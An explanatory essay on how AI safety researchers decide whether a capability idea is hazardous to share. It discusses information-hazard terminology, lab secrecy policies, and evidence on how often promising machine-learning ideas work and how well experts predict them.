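# How AI safety researchers judge whether their own capability ideas are dangerous

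## What makes a capability idea dangerous?

Capabilities research makes artificial intelligence (AI) systems more powerful or cheaper to build, whatever its purpose. Alignment research aims to make those systems pursue what their developers, or humanity as a whole, intend. Because capabilities research is defined by its effect and alignment research by its aim, a single project can be both. This overlap troubles many people in AI safety, the wider field concerned with preventing harm from AI, because they fear that very powerful systems will arrive before anyone knows how to align them. On that view, anything that speeds up capabilities leaves less time to solve alignment, so a safety researcher who discovers a way to make AI more capable has to decide whether to tell anyone.

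A capability idea is an untested or lightly tested thought about how to make AI systems more powerful or cheaper. Researchers usually have to judge whether it is dangerous before they have a result. A hypothetical researcher works on interpretability, the branch of safety research that tries to find out what goes on inside a trained neural network. While studying a small language model, she notices that the training algorithm keeps adjusting some of the network's weights, the internal numbers that training changes, and then undoing the adjustments a few steps later. She thinks an algorithm that skipped those adjustments might produce an equally good model at half the cost. She has two plots and some arithmetic on a whiteboard, but she has not yet run the modified algorithm.

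If she is right, a company that trains large models could keep the saving or spend it on twice as much training.

### Words for harmful information

The general term for this kind of danger, "information hazard", comes from philosophy. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and so causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He deliberately excluded the harms of false information. So if a modified algorithm is supposed to cut costs but does not, the idea is not an information hazard in his sense, however alarming it sounds. A digest of writing on the subject, compiled by Nonlinear, an incubator for projects aimed at the long-term future, sensibly suggests the term "potential information hazard" for information that has only some chance of doing harm.

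Four of the many types of hazard Bostrom listed bear on the training trick. Working code for it would be a data hazard, where the danger lies in specific details. A one-paragraph description would be an idea hazard, where the general idea is enough because a suitably prepared developer can fill in the rest. Bostrom's example is the idea of building a bomb from a fission reaction. An attention hazard requires no new information, because pointing to something already public can raise the risk if it singles out a potent idea among many useless ones. A development hazard arises when progress in a field gives people new powers with bad consequences, even if no particular enemy is waiting to use them. Bostrom explicitly did not try to determine how common or serious such harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of open information.

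People on the internet forums where much of the AI safety discussion takes place shortened "information hazard" to "infohazard" and gave it a second meaning. In *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, Yudkowsky (2022) wanted to keep the word for information that the hearer would rather not hear, such as the ending of a novel. He settled on "exfohazard" for information that might even benefit the person who knows it but that society would much prefer nobody knew, such as a cheap recipe for nuclear weapons. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* (Ruthenis, 2022) defines an exfohazard as information that leads to bad outcomes if a large fraction of society knows it. The training trick, if it works, is an exfohazard, since knowing it would do the researcher herself no harm. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), written for the staff of an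 alignment company, notes that people use "infohazard" in both senses and then applies it to information that speeds up the arrival of powerful AI.

Safety work can also improve capabilities without anyone having a separate capability idea. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls this side effect a "capabilities externality". A team that wants to raise a model's score on a safety measure can change the model so that only that score rises, or it can make the model more capable in general, which also raises the safety score. The general improvement is the externality. For example, a model can become more truthful by being more honest, by being better calibrated (its confidence matches how often it is right) or by knowing more, and knowing more is a capability. The paper proposes measuring both the safety score and a stand-in for general ability, such as accuracy at recognising images.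 That works for a finished method, but the interpretability researcher has only an idea for one, so she has nothing to measure yet.

When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, explained its approach to secrecy, it emphasised how hard such side effects are to foresee. MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) offers two comparisons. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, which shows how large the error can be. It doesn't make computers faster, and an alignment insight of that sort would be safe to spread. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. MIRI's staff couldn't tell in advance which of the two their own insights would resemble, so they regarded many of them as "potentially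 capabilities-relevant until proven harmless". The training trick is easier to classify because its use is obvious. It is less clear whether the trick works, and whether anyone needs to hear it from her.

### Five conditions for harm

For her to do harm by sharing the idea, all of the following must hold:

1. The idea is correct.
2. It still works at large scale.
3. It is new to those who could use it.
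4. Someone acts on it because she shared it.
5. Others would not have reached it soon anyway.

The list of conditions rests on the premise that faster progress in capabilities is bad on balance, which not everyone in the field accepts without qualification. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* calls the effect of greater capabilities on safety mixed, since more capable models could avoid some failures and cause others. Cheaper training would also help safety researchers who train their own models. Someone who rejects the premise can stop worrying here. If the premise is accepted, an idea may still not be dangerous if it fails to meet one of the conditions.

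Her idea could be wrong for mundane reasons. She may have recorded the weights only every tenth step, and the cancelling adjustments may be an artefact of the recording. The adjustments may matter even though the algorithm later undoes them, because the network has to pass through some intermediate state to reach a good one. Or the adjustments may be wasted, but working out which ones to skip might take as much computation as making them.

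Suppose she runs the algorithm and it halves the cost of training her small model. That model might have ten million weights, and the models that worry her have many thousands of times as many. The algorithm could save only a tenth of the cost at a billion weights and nothing beyond that, for instance because larger networks already waste fewer adjustments. To see the trend, she would need to train a series of increasingly large models, and she may well exhaust her budget before reaching the sizes that matter.

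Novelty is hard to check because an idea has to be compared with the frontier, meaning the best methods and systems in existence, including those that companies keep secret. A researcher may find no record of her trick because several companies already use it and none has published it. She may also find it in an old conference paper under another name, but drawing attention to it could still be dangerous. Nonlinear's digest warns against assuming that technically available information is widely known in practice. It gives the example of poisoned Tylenol capsules, a crime that had long been feasible but happened repeatedly once it got publicity. Similarly, if every large developer has overlooked the old paper, a post about it could have the same effect as a new idea, which is an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

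Even a correct and novel idea has no effect until somebody uses it. MIRI observed that machine-learning researchers were not using its theory of logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, though it added that they were not supposed to, since the theory served to clear up a confusion. Engineers at a large company may never see a researcher's post, or may not believe it. They may also try the idea and drop it because it clashes with something else in their training process. Even if they test the idea, the post made no difference if they had already thought of it independently.

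The last factor is timing. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* (Ruthenis, 2023) argued that if a colleague confides a dangerous idea to someone who would have found it alone a week later, that person owes the colleague only a week of silence. The harm of publishing is limited in the same way. If another group would have found the training trick in three months, publishing it brings cheaper training forward by at most three months. Nonlinear's digest uses the term "counterfactual rarity" for how few other people have the information or will soon get it, and suggests considering how much specialised knowledge the idea takes, how counterintuitive it is and how strong the incentives are to find it. The incentives count against the trick being rare, since everyone who trains large models pays for the training and would like to pay less. But she was looking at step-by-step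 changes in individual weights, which an engineer watching the overall error might never do.

Since harm requires every condition, its probability is a product, in which each factor assumes that the conditions before it hold:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(1)\,P(2\mid 1)\,P(3\mid 1,2)\,P(4\mid 1,2,3)\,P(5\mid 1,2,3,4)$$

If each of the five steps has an even chance, the probability of all five is 1 in 32, or about 3%. If each has an 80% chance, it is about 33%. These figures are only illustrations, but they show that moderate doubts compound quickly and that the result depends heavily on the size of those doubts. Someone who splits a question into five parts and slightly underestimates each probability will therefore get a total that is reassuring but much too low.

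The conditions also affect one another's likelihood, so each factor has to be a conditional probability. A large saving that is easy to demonstrate makes the idea more likely to be correct, but also more likely to have been found already. A convincing test at large scale makes readers more likely to act. The product gives only the chance of some harm, not its size, so a trick that saves 5% and arrives a month early can meet all five conditions and still matter very little.

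### What the researcher can do

A researcher with a capability idea has four broad choices. She can drop it and say nothing, test it privately, tell a few people she trusts, or publish it. Nonlinear's digest lists finer variants, such as sharing only the harmless part, wording the idea so that it is harder to misuse, and watching whether others are getting close to it. The simplest argument for waiting is that she can still publish later, but she cannot make readers forget an idea once it is published. Keeping quiet is also risky if people notice, because, as Bostrom pointed out, an adversary who sees someone hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

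Safety researchers disagree about whether to publish or withhold ideas by default. In November 2018 MIRI announced a "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, under which most of its results would stay inside the organisation unless its staff explicitly decided to release them. Conjecture published its own rules on 29 July 2022, with separate levels for secret, private and public work. By August 2023 outspoken critics within the alignment field were objecting that secrecy prevents the criticism that would refute bad ideas. Leake (2024) made a stronger call for secrecy on 2 May 2024 in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, urging researchers to keep practically all ideas about AI private on the ground that almost any of them might help capabilities more than alignment.

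Researchers in both camps can check very few of the five conditions alone. They can test privately whether an idea works on small models, but they probably need someone else's computers to test it on large ones. To judge novelty and timing, they need people who know what the leading companies are doing. They can't be certain whether anyone would act on the idea until they share it. MIRI expected to lose outside feedback under its policy and listed this as a drawback. Newcomers also have less experience to rely on. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, a forum post on the dangers of publishing, now opens with a note in which the writer withdraws part of their endorsement because they had been "simply too new to the field" to judge how dangerous a given piece of research was.

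An interpretability researcher who shares a capability idea may find out that it was dangerous by seeing somebody use it. If she drops the idea and tells nobody, she loses the tests and criticism that could have shown whether it needed to be kept secret. She then can't tell whether the idea was dangerous or worthless, because nothing happens in either case, and she will be no better at judging her next idea of this kind.

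## How often do promising machine-learning ideas work?

The interpretability researcher can estimate the chance that her training trick works before she runs it. A few groups have taken similar ideas with encouraging published results and retested them under equal conditions. The share that still worked is a base rate, and she needs a good reason to think her own idea is more likely to succeed.

### Faster optimisers

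Her trick changes the optimiser, the part of a training program that sets how far each weight moves at each step. For years most developers of language models have used an optimiser called AdamW, and researchers keep proposing replacements. They typically claim to train an equally good model 1.4 to 2 times as fast, and one team claimed 3 times. Her trick would halve the cost of training, a 2× speed-up, so it would be an ordinary claim. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) noted in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that hardly anyone had adopted these replacements for large models. The notable exception was Kimi K2, whose developers used a variant of one called Muon.

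Wen and colleagues suspected that the original comparisons were unfair. Users must choose an optimiser's settings, such as the learning rate, which scales the size of every step. People who invent an optimiser tend to tune its settings carefully, then run AdamW with settings copied from an older paper. Many had copied them from the recipe for GPT-3. When Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe, AdamW became up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights. So a new optimiser could appear twice as fast as AdamW just because its learning rate was better tuned.

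For the retest they trained models of four sizes, from 130 million to 1.2 billion weights, with AdamW and ten rivals. On the smaller models they varied one setting at a time, kept any change that helped, and repeated this for each optimiser until nothing improved. They also varied the amount of training text, which they counted in tokens (words or fragments of words). To turn the results into speed-ups, they fitted a curve for AdamW's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

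$$\hat{L}_N(D) = \alpha_N D^{-B_N} + \beta_N$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants fitted separately for each model size. If a rival optimizer reached a certain loss after $D_{\text{rival}}$ tokens, the curve gave the number of tokens, $D_{\text{AdamW}}$, that AdamW would have needed to reach the same loss. The speed-up was $D_{\text{AdamW}}/D_{\text{rival}}$.

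No rival optimiser achieved more than a 1.4× speed-up over AdamW, and the largest speed-ups came on the smallest models. At 1.2 billion weights, where Wen and colleagues tried only a few strong candidates, the speed-up fell to about 1.1×, and the models scored no better on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. Even 1.1× may overstate the gain, because they counted tokens rather than time, and the best-performing family of optimisers does extra work at each step. A good implementation can keep that extra work below 10%, but the gain itself is only about 10%. Their fitted curves predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights, though they tested nothing that large.

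Several of these optimisers did beat a well-tuned AdamW by a small margin, but the claims made for them mostly failed. Soap came closest to its advertised figure, a modest 1.4×, and its inventors were among the few who had tuned the AdamW baseline separately. Sophia's inventors had also tuned their baseline, but their program didn't fully shuffle the training text, which changed the best learning rate for AdamW. Sophia's claimed 2× speedup largely disappeared in the retest. Careful testers can also disagree. Another group ran a similar benchmark at about the same time and ranked two other optimisers above Muon, probably because its tests processed less text per step.

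### Changes to the Transformer

The Transformer is the type of network behind almost all current language models. By 2021 researchers had published many modifications to it, but few people used any of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) reimplemented several dozen in a single codebase, compared each with a standard Transformer of 223 million weights, and found that most made no meaningful difference.

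Some of the exceptions were minor changes, such as a different activation function (the simple formula that a network applies to the signals inside it). Others needed extra weights or slower training to achieve their improvement. Several more were first developed in the codebase that Narang and colleagues used for the tests, which suggests that their benefits depended on details of that code.

The team tried to address two possible objections. The first was that they might have programmed the modifications incorrectly, so they wrote to the inventors of 12 of them. Six replied, and all six confirmed that the new version was correct. The second was that the modifications might have needed their own settings, so the team tried 25 configurations of one promising design, the Universal Transformer. Two beat the first attempt. The best reached a loss of 2.265, which was worse than the 2.182 the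 standard Transformer had reached after the same number of steps without special tuning.

Five years later, a team at Tencent repeated the exercise with newer ideas and larger models. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 modifications at 1.2 billion weights (the paper's count of 20 includes the unmodified baseline). The team trained the baseline three times from different random starting points to measure how much its score varied by chance. Relative to that variation, six modifications looked better than the baseline, six looked worse and seven were indistinguishable from it. But if each of 19 tests has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 62%. After a correction for this, two improvements remained. One of them, HybridNorm, then failed at 3 billion weights, where training broke down in all three attempts.

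That leaves one idea out of 19, Softpick, a one-line change to attention that raised average accuracy from 48.3% to 49.2%. But one in 19 is probably too low as a base rate. Seven of the more promising candidates completed training at 3 billion weights, and all seven beat the baseline, including two that had been indistinguishable from it at 1.2 billion and now finished first and third. The larger baseline was trained only once, so an unlucky run could have made all seven look better than they were, but their margins were several times the variation seen at 1.2 billion. Between one and seven of the 19 seem to have been real improvements, all of them small.

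The 2021 count is also uncertain. Zhao and colleagues put it at about five successes out of more than 40, while the original paper's discussion lists about ten ideas that helped, including those that needed more compute to run. Either way, a minority worked, even though somebody had already built and tested each idea and thought it worth publishing.

### Where the large gains came from

If most ideas fail and the successful ones add a percentage point, it is puzzling that training now takes so much less computation. Ho and colleagues (2024), the usual reference, estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which changes produced this gain.

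The team started with a small modern Transformer and reversed its improvements one at a time, measuring how much more computation it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements were worth less than a factor of 2, and many less than 1.5. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7×, but the team measured only 7.9× when it made all the changes together, including the switch to the Transformer itself. Adding estimates from other papers for improvements it hadn't tested still left the total below 100×.

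The missing gains seem to come from two changes that help more when a developer has more computation. One was the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. The other was the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule, which corrected how developers divide training computation between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended too little text in an influential 2020 paper, partly because their experiments were small.

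Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated both effects to the training budgets of 2023. They credited the switch to the Transformer with a factor of 352, the better division of the budget with 3.7, and everything else they could account for with about 2.6, for a total of roughly 3,360. Because the gains multiply, the natural way to apportion credit is by logarithms:

$$\frac{\log(352 \times 3.7)}{\log 3360} \approx 0.88$$

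So two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed progress, and the Transformer alone for 72%.

The team extrapolated these figures from very small models, with at most 29 million weights, to compute budgets many thousands of times larger. The exact factors depend heavily on how well the team tuned its LSTM, but the Transformer's lead is large enough that it would remain even if the estimates were quite wrong. The two changes also still accounted for most of the gain when the key estimate was varied by 25% in either direction. The team ran no experiments on training data, which may matter a good deal. Their total also falls short of the 22,000 by an unexplained factor of about 6.5, which could include many small improvements.

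The second of the five conditions for harm, that an idea still works at large scale, is harder to judge than the optimiser results suggest. The new optimisers lost most of their advantage as models grew, but the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM increased with scale. When Gundlach and colleagues set an easy target for the loss, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the Transformer, and with a harder target it needed 29 times as much. The Chinchilla correction would barely have shown up in a small experiment, because the old and new rules agree at that size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as established that progress in algorithms has mostly favoured large scales. A small test can therefore overstate or understate how well an idea works at large scale, and a researcher testing it on a model with ten million weights can't tell which from a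 single result.

Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that efficiency doubles about every eight months, so a true 2× speed-up is worth about eight months of the field's ordinary progress and a 1.4× speed-up is worth about four. The 1.1× speed-up from the best optimisers at 1.2 billion weights is worth about five weeks.

### Product ideas in controlled trials

Software companies have a better record of their failures than machine-learning researchers do. Before changing a website, a company can show the new version to a random group of users and the old version to another, then compare the groups on a measure chosen in advance. Every change tested this way gets a result, including the ideas that nobody would write a paper about.

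In *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (2009), Kohavi, Crook and colleagues called their results humbling. Many ideas that had passed every internal evaluation and been built failed to improve the measure they were designed to improve. Microsoft's *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (2013) reports that fewer than a third of ideas succeed, and fewer still in a product that is already heavily optimised. Kohavi (2022) listed success rates of 33% for Microsoft as a whole, 15% for its search engine Bing, 10% for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% for Airbnb's search.

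Changing a web page is very different from changing a training algorithm, so the percentages don't carry over directly, but the pattern might. Language model training is more like Bing than like a neglected website, because thousands of well-paid people have already looked for the easy gains.

A low success rate also weakens the evidence from any one test. In Kohavi, in *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, there is a worked example. If a third of ideas succeed, an idea with a statistically significant result has an 89% chance of being a real success. If only one in 500 succeeds, the chance is 3.1%. His numbers fit a test that detects a real improvement 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If $p$ is the chance that the idea works before anyone tests it, then

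$$P(\text{works} \mid \text{positive test}) = \frac{0.8\,p}{0.8\,p + 0.05\,(1-p)}$$

For an idea that starts with a 1 in 20 chance of working, this comes to about 46%. So if the interpretability researcher runs her algorithm once on a small model and gets a clean positive result, the algorithm may still be more likely to fail than to work. This also assumes the test was fair, and the optimiser studies show how easily an honest person can run an unfair one.

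### The failures nobody publishes

All the retested modifications had already succeeded once. The Tencent study included only ideas that had at least one published evaluation on a model with half a billion weights or more, and enough detail for someone else to rebuild them. Kohavi similarly observed that a website feature is more likely to succeed if a competitor has tested and kept it than if it is a fresh idea. A researcher's untested idea has passed no such filter, so it should be less likely to work than the published ones.

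It is hard to say how much lower, because nobody counts the ideas that are abandoned early. Beren Millidge, an alignment researcher, blames the difficulty of publishing negative results. A doctoral student who tries something simple and finds that it doesn't work usually moves on without publishing the result. The next person searches the literature, finds nothing and concludes that the idea is new. Millidge writes that apparent gaps in the literature are often "dead-zones of failed PhD projects". He compares capabilities research to a fairly efficient market, where so many people are looking for bargains that someone has probably already examined any obvious one.

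A made-up example illustrates how strong this effect could be. Suppose that one in four ideas people try looks good enough to publish, and that one in five of those survives a fair retest. If none of the discarded ideas would have worked, an untried idea has a one in 20 chance of working. The real figures could easily be several times higher or lower.

The published literature lacks some of the successes as well as most of the failures, because companies have good reason to keep their best improvements secret. The true share of working ideas is therefore somewhat higher than the public evidence suggests. This doesn't make a newcomer's idea much more dangerous, since an idea that large companies already use in secret fails the novelty condition.

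A persuasive explanation doesn't make an idea much more likely to work. Batch normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network on a steady scale during training, and Adam, the optimiser from which AdamW descends, were both great successes, but arguably for reasons other than the ones their inventors had in mind. Bayesian neural networks, which replace each weight with a range of plausible values to represent uncertainty, attracted a great deal of brilliant work that has made little practical difference to the field. Many clever schemes for building human knowledge about a problem into the structure of a network also came to nothing, and some probably did harm in the long run. Newcomers mostly hear about the ideas that worked, along with tidy explanations that people sometimes worked out afterwards.

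Researchers can evidently be wrong about why an idea worked even after it has succeeded, and their explanations keep changing. They long believed that plain stochastic gradient descent, the simplest optimiser, was inherently worse than Adam for training Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues point to recent work in which the gap nearly closed once the experimenters found the right settings. How well researchers can predict which ideas will succeed is a separate question.

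### Rare large insights

A base rate counts every idea equally, even though some matter more than others. People who worry about dangerous ideas are worried about unusually important ones, like the Transformer. If one change out of hundreds supplied 72% of the progress over a decade, they can learn very little about the next such idea from the finding that most changes fail.

Beren accepts part of this. He thinks the impact of scientific work follows a log-normal distribution, in which a few outliers matter far more than the typical contribution. But he argues that progress still comes from large numbers of people building on each other's results, and that alignment researchers overrate the lone genius. Some readers who discussed his essay on an alignment forum replied that the argument should be about ideas rather than people. A field can depend on a very compact idea, such as quantum mechanics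 or the decision to train very deep networks by gradient descent. Working out the consequences takes thousands of people, but they can start once the idea exists, and one person or a small group may well have come up with it.

Their test case was Claude Shannon, who founded information theory at Bell Labs in the 1940s. Shannon showed that any channel has a single capacity, measured in bits, whereas engineers before him had assumed that different kinds of message needed different kinds of channel. He also showed that any message source has a rate of information, measured in the same unit. If that rate is below the channel's capacity, a suitable code can make transmission errors as rare as desired. If Shannon's insight was decades ahead of its time, one person can sometimes change the course of a field by publishing or withholding an idea.

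The sceptics said that Shannon was early by a few years at most. Ralph Hartley had published a theory of information transmission in 1928. Wartime cryptography had also made the old problem of transmission errors urgent, because a human reader can repair a garbled word in plain text but not in an encrypted message. Efficient error-correcting codes were impractical without digital computers, which were only just arriving. The sceptics concluded that Shannon was one of the first people to face the problem, and that someone else would have solved it soon. One sceptic added that the practical gain was small. An early error-correcting code used 7 bits to protect 4 bits of data, while a cruder scheme that any engineer could have devised used 10. The sceptic argued that this 30% saving hardly matters when hardware costs halve every two or three years.

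I think Shannon's defenders had the stronger historical argument on the evidence they produced, although the evidence was thin on both sides. Telegraph operators had struggled with noisy lines since the nineteenth century and sometimes had to send a message across the Atlantic several times. Efficient codes would have helped them even if clerks had to do the arithmetic by hand, yet nobody devised any. Richard Hamming, who shared an office with Shannon, devised the first one within a few years of Shannon's theory. There is no sign that a rival was about to publish the central theorems, whereas several groups were on the way to inventing the transistor, which also came from Bell Labs.

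The two cases seem to differ in whether people could see the problem. Everyone in the telephone business wanted a better amplifier than the vacuum tube, so several groups looked for one and the individual inventors mattered less. Before Shannon, hardly anyone thought there was a general answer to how much capacity different kinds of message would need on the same line.

By that standard the training trick is like the transistor. The problem is familiar, many researchers work on optimisers, and the retests give a reasonable idea of what happens to a claimed 2× speed-up. The retests are much less useful for judging an idea that changes what researchers think the problem is. Nobody can retest such an idea under equal conditions until someone has turned it into a specific change to an existing system, and by then it has already been developed beyond a proposal.

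## How well can researchers predict which ideas will work?

A base rate is only a starting point, because the interpretability researcher knows things about her trick that a count of other people's ideas leaves out. She may feel sure that it is better than most. To be right about that, she has to judge from a description whether an idea will work, judge whether anyone else already has it, and know how far to discount her opinion because the idea is her own. Someone can have one of these skills without the others.

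### Choosing the better of two ideas

Jiaxin Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested how well experts can judge research ideas from descriptions in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. (This is not the Wen of the optimiser retests.) Experts read descriptions of two ideas with the same goal, such as getting a language model to break its own rules, and said which they thought had performed better. The descriptions left out all results. Each pair came from a single published paper that had compared both ideas on at least three standard tests, and the winner was the idea that did better on most of them.

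The 25 experts worked on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. They had written an average of 19 papers each, and about two-thirds had published on the topic they were judging. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes per pair. The majority picked the winner in 22 pairs (48.9%), about the same as chance.

With only 45 pairs, the true accuracy of such a panel could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 63%. Wen and colleagues also report an accuracy of 60% when they keep only the best expert on each topic, but they chose those experts using the same answers they then scored. If five people guessed on nine pairs by tossing coins, the best of them would get about 69% right on average, so the 60% is no evidence of skill. The experts also agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance. An individual expert matched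 the panel's majority 75% of the time, compared with 69% for a panel of five coin-tossers.

When the more mathematically complex idea had performed worse, the experts often still predicted that it would do better. The arithmetic on the interpretability researcher's whiteboard may likewise lead her to overestimate how well her idea will work.

The descriptions did contain useful clues. Wen and colleagues trained the language model GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. It chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 new pairs. It also got 29 of the experts' 45 pairs right, which the team had picked to be difficult. The panel got 22, and the difference is too small to show convincingly that the model was better. On unpublished projects, whose results it can't have seen, the model got 21 of 33 right. The team could not rule out that it relied on superficial features of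 the descriptions.

The interpretability researcher has some advantages over the panel, because she has spent more than nine minutes on her idea and has seen some data. She also has a slightly different question, which is whether the trick beats a well-tuned standard optimiser rather than which of two new methods is better.

### Ratings before and after the work

Experts might do better with a full proposal and a rating scale. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* by having 43 researchers carry out ideas that other experts had already rated. Each researcher chose a topic and received a random idea within it. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas and a language model had written 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the results without knowing where the ideas came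 from.

On a scale of 1 to 10, the human ideas had an average expected effectiveness of 4.83 before the work and an average measured effectiveness of 4.78 after it. The first group of experts predicted the average accurately but showed almost no sign of knowing which ideas would do well, as the correlation between the two scores for individual ideas was 0.02. They overestimated the language model's ideas, whose average fell from 6.00 to 4.13, with a correlation of 0.17. For those ideas, the reviewers' excitement scores before and after the work were negatively correlated, at −0.32.

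With 19 ideas, the correlation is very imprecise, and the data are compatible with a true value of 0.4. Different people also did the scoring before and after, and because reviewers disagree with one another, this pushes any correlation towards zero. All the ideas concerned prompting, the wording and sequencing of instructions to a language model, because such ideas take few resources to test. The study therefore makes it hard to assume that experts have much foresight about training algorithms, though it doesn't prove that they have none.

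The reviewers' comments suggest part of the reason. Before the experiments, many assumed the method would work and asked whether it would then be interesting. One reviewer admitted the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". Afterwards, reviewers noticed that some methods took a lot of resources to run or had beaten only weak competitors. One proposal relied partly on a dataset that turned out not to exist.

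A weak forecaster should barely change anyone's mind about an idea that probably fails. As with a positive test, the result depends on $p$, the chance that the idea works beforehand. If a judge is right with probability $a$, whether the idea works or not, and predicts success, then

$$P(\text{works} \mid \text{judge says yes}) = \frac{a\,p}{a\,p + (1-a)(1-p)}$$

If, for illustration, 1 in 20 untried ideas works, an endorsement from a judge who is right 60% of the time raises an idea's estimated chance of working from 5% to about 7%. An endorsement from a judge who is right 77% of the time raises it to 15%. These estimates are rough, because accuracy at choosing the better of two ideas doesn't translate exactly into accuracy at judging whether a single idea will work, but they suggest that an expert's enthusiasm is weak evidence at these levels of skill.

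### What makes forecasts better

Work in 2026 has mostly tested language models rather than people. These tests are still informative about human forecasting, because experimenters can control exactly what information a model has. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 results from nine research settings and had models predict the effects of further changes. They compared the predicted and actual rankings using a correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Across five of the settings, the correlation averaged 0.51 when models had only their general knowledge and 0.77 when they were also given the results of earlier experiments in the same setting.

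More reasoning helped much less than access to records of past runs. In one setting, increasing a model's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving the model the records at the lowest level raised the correlation to 0.89. Of 13 models, the weakest with the records did better than the strongest without them. Records from other settings also helped, though less. If people are similar, an engineer with access to a company's archive of past runs can judge a training trick far better than an equally clever outsider.

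*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested prediction without any such archive. Five models predicted how 269 changes would affect solutions to small machine-learning competitions. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.49 with the outcomes, meaning that the two shared about half their variation. The 82% overstates how well the model would do on ordinary research, because the experimenters had asked for half of the ideas to make the solution worse.

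Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes, since a line fitted to predicted change against actual change had a slope of only 0.61 for Opus 5.5. But a sensible forecaster who is unsure should predict less extreme changes than those that occur. If predictions are right on average, the slope of that line equals $R^2$, which here would be 0.49. The observed slope is steeper, so the predictions were slightly too bold. Fitting the line the other way round gives

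$$\frac{R^2}{\text{slope}} = \frac{0.49}{0.61} \approx 0.8$$

When Opus 5.5 predicted a large change, the actual change averaged about 80% of the prediction. For the other four models, it averaged roughly 60% to 70%. A person who predicts a large gain should probably expect a similar shortfall.

Forecasts help more with some kinds of work than others. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested a model's forecasts made when training runs had used a fifth of their budget. The forecasts saved at least a third of the training budget on experiments in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. In later stages, they were no better than continuing the runs that were already ahead. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments given earlier results from the same project. The models closed about half the gap between the accuracy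 of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation would allow.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, but to design experiments rather than forecast their results. The strongest of these experts first measured how much a score varied across repeats of the same run, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. This habit doesn't require foresight, and it would spare the interpretability researcher some false hopes about her trick.

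### Judging one's own ideas

Researchers know their own work better than anyone else does, but they also want it to succeed. Authors who submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021, a large machine-learning conference, estimated the chance that their papers would be accepted. The organisers had told them that the recent acceptance rate was about 21%, and the actual rate that year was 25.8%. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (2022) found that estimates up to 35% matched the real acceptance rates fairly well. Above 35%, the estimates had no relation to the outcome, so a paper given an 80% chance was no more likely to be accepted than one given 40%. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024) cites a survey at an engineering-education conference in which authors were similarly optimistic.

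Authors predict better when they compare their own papers with one another. At ICML 2023, another large machine-learning conference, 1,342 researchers ranked the papers they had submitted. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) found that the papers they ranked highest gathered twice as many citations over 16 months as those they ranked lowest. However, the researchers had already seen their experimental results, and they may have promoted their favourites. The interpretability researcher's preference for this trick over her other ideas may therefore be some evidence that it will work, but her feeling that it has a 70% chance of working probably isn't.

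*Balancing on the Creative High-Wire* (Berg, 2016) provides the best evidence on how creators compare with outside judges. It studied 339 circus professionals, some of whom created acts while others managed shows and chose which acts to include. According to Lee (2016), writing for Stanford's business school, each of them watched 10 videos from a collection of more than 150 and predicted how much audiences would like, share and pay for each act. These predictions were then compared with the responses of more than 13,000 audience members. Creators overestimated their own acts, but they judged their peers' acts more accurately than managers did.

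Managers tended to undervalue unusual acts, some of which became the biggest successes. Most managers had once been creators, so a lack of creative experience can't fully explain this. Berg suspects that producing ideas keeps people open to new ways of succeeding. In a follow-up experiment, he randomly assigned people either to invent products or to write criteria for judging them, and the inventors were more likely to spot the best of four new products. According to the summary in Wharton's *Funded Phd Research*, creators lost their advantage over managers when their own poor ideas had previously succeeded.

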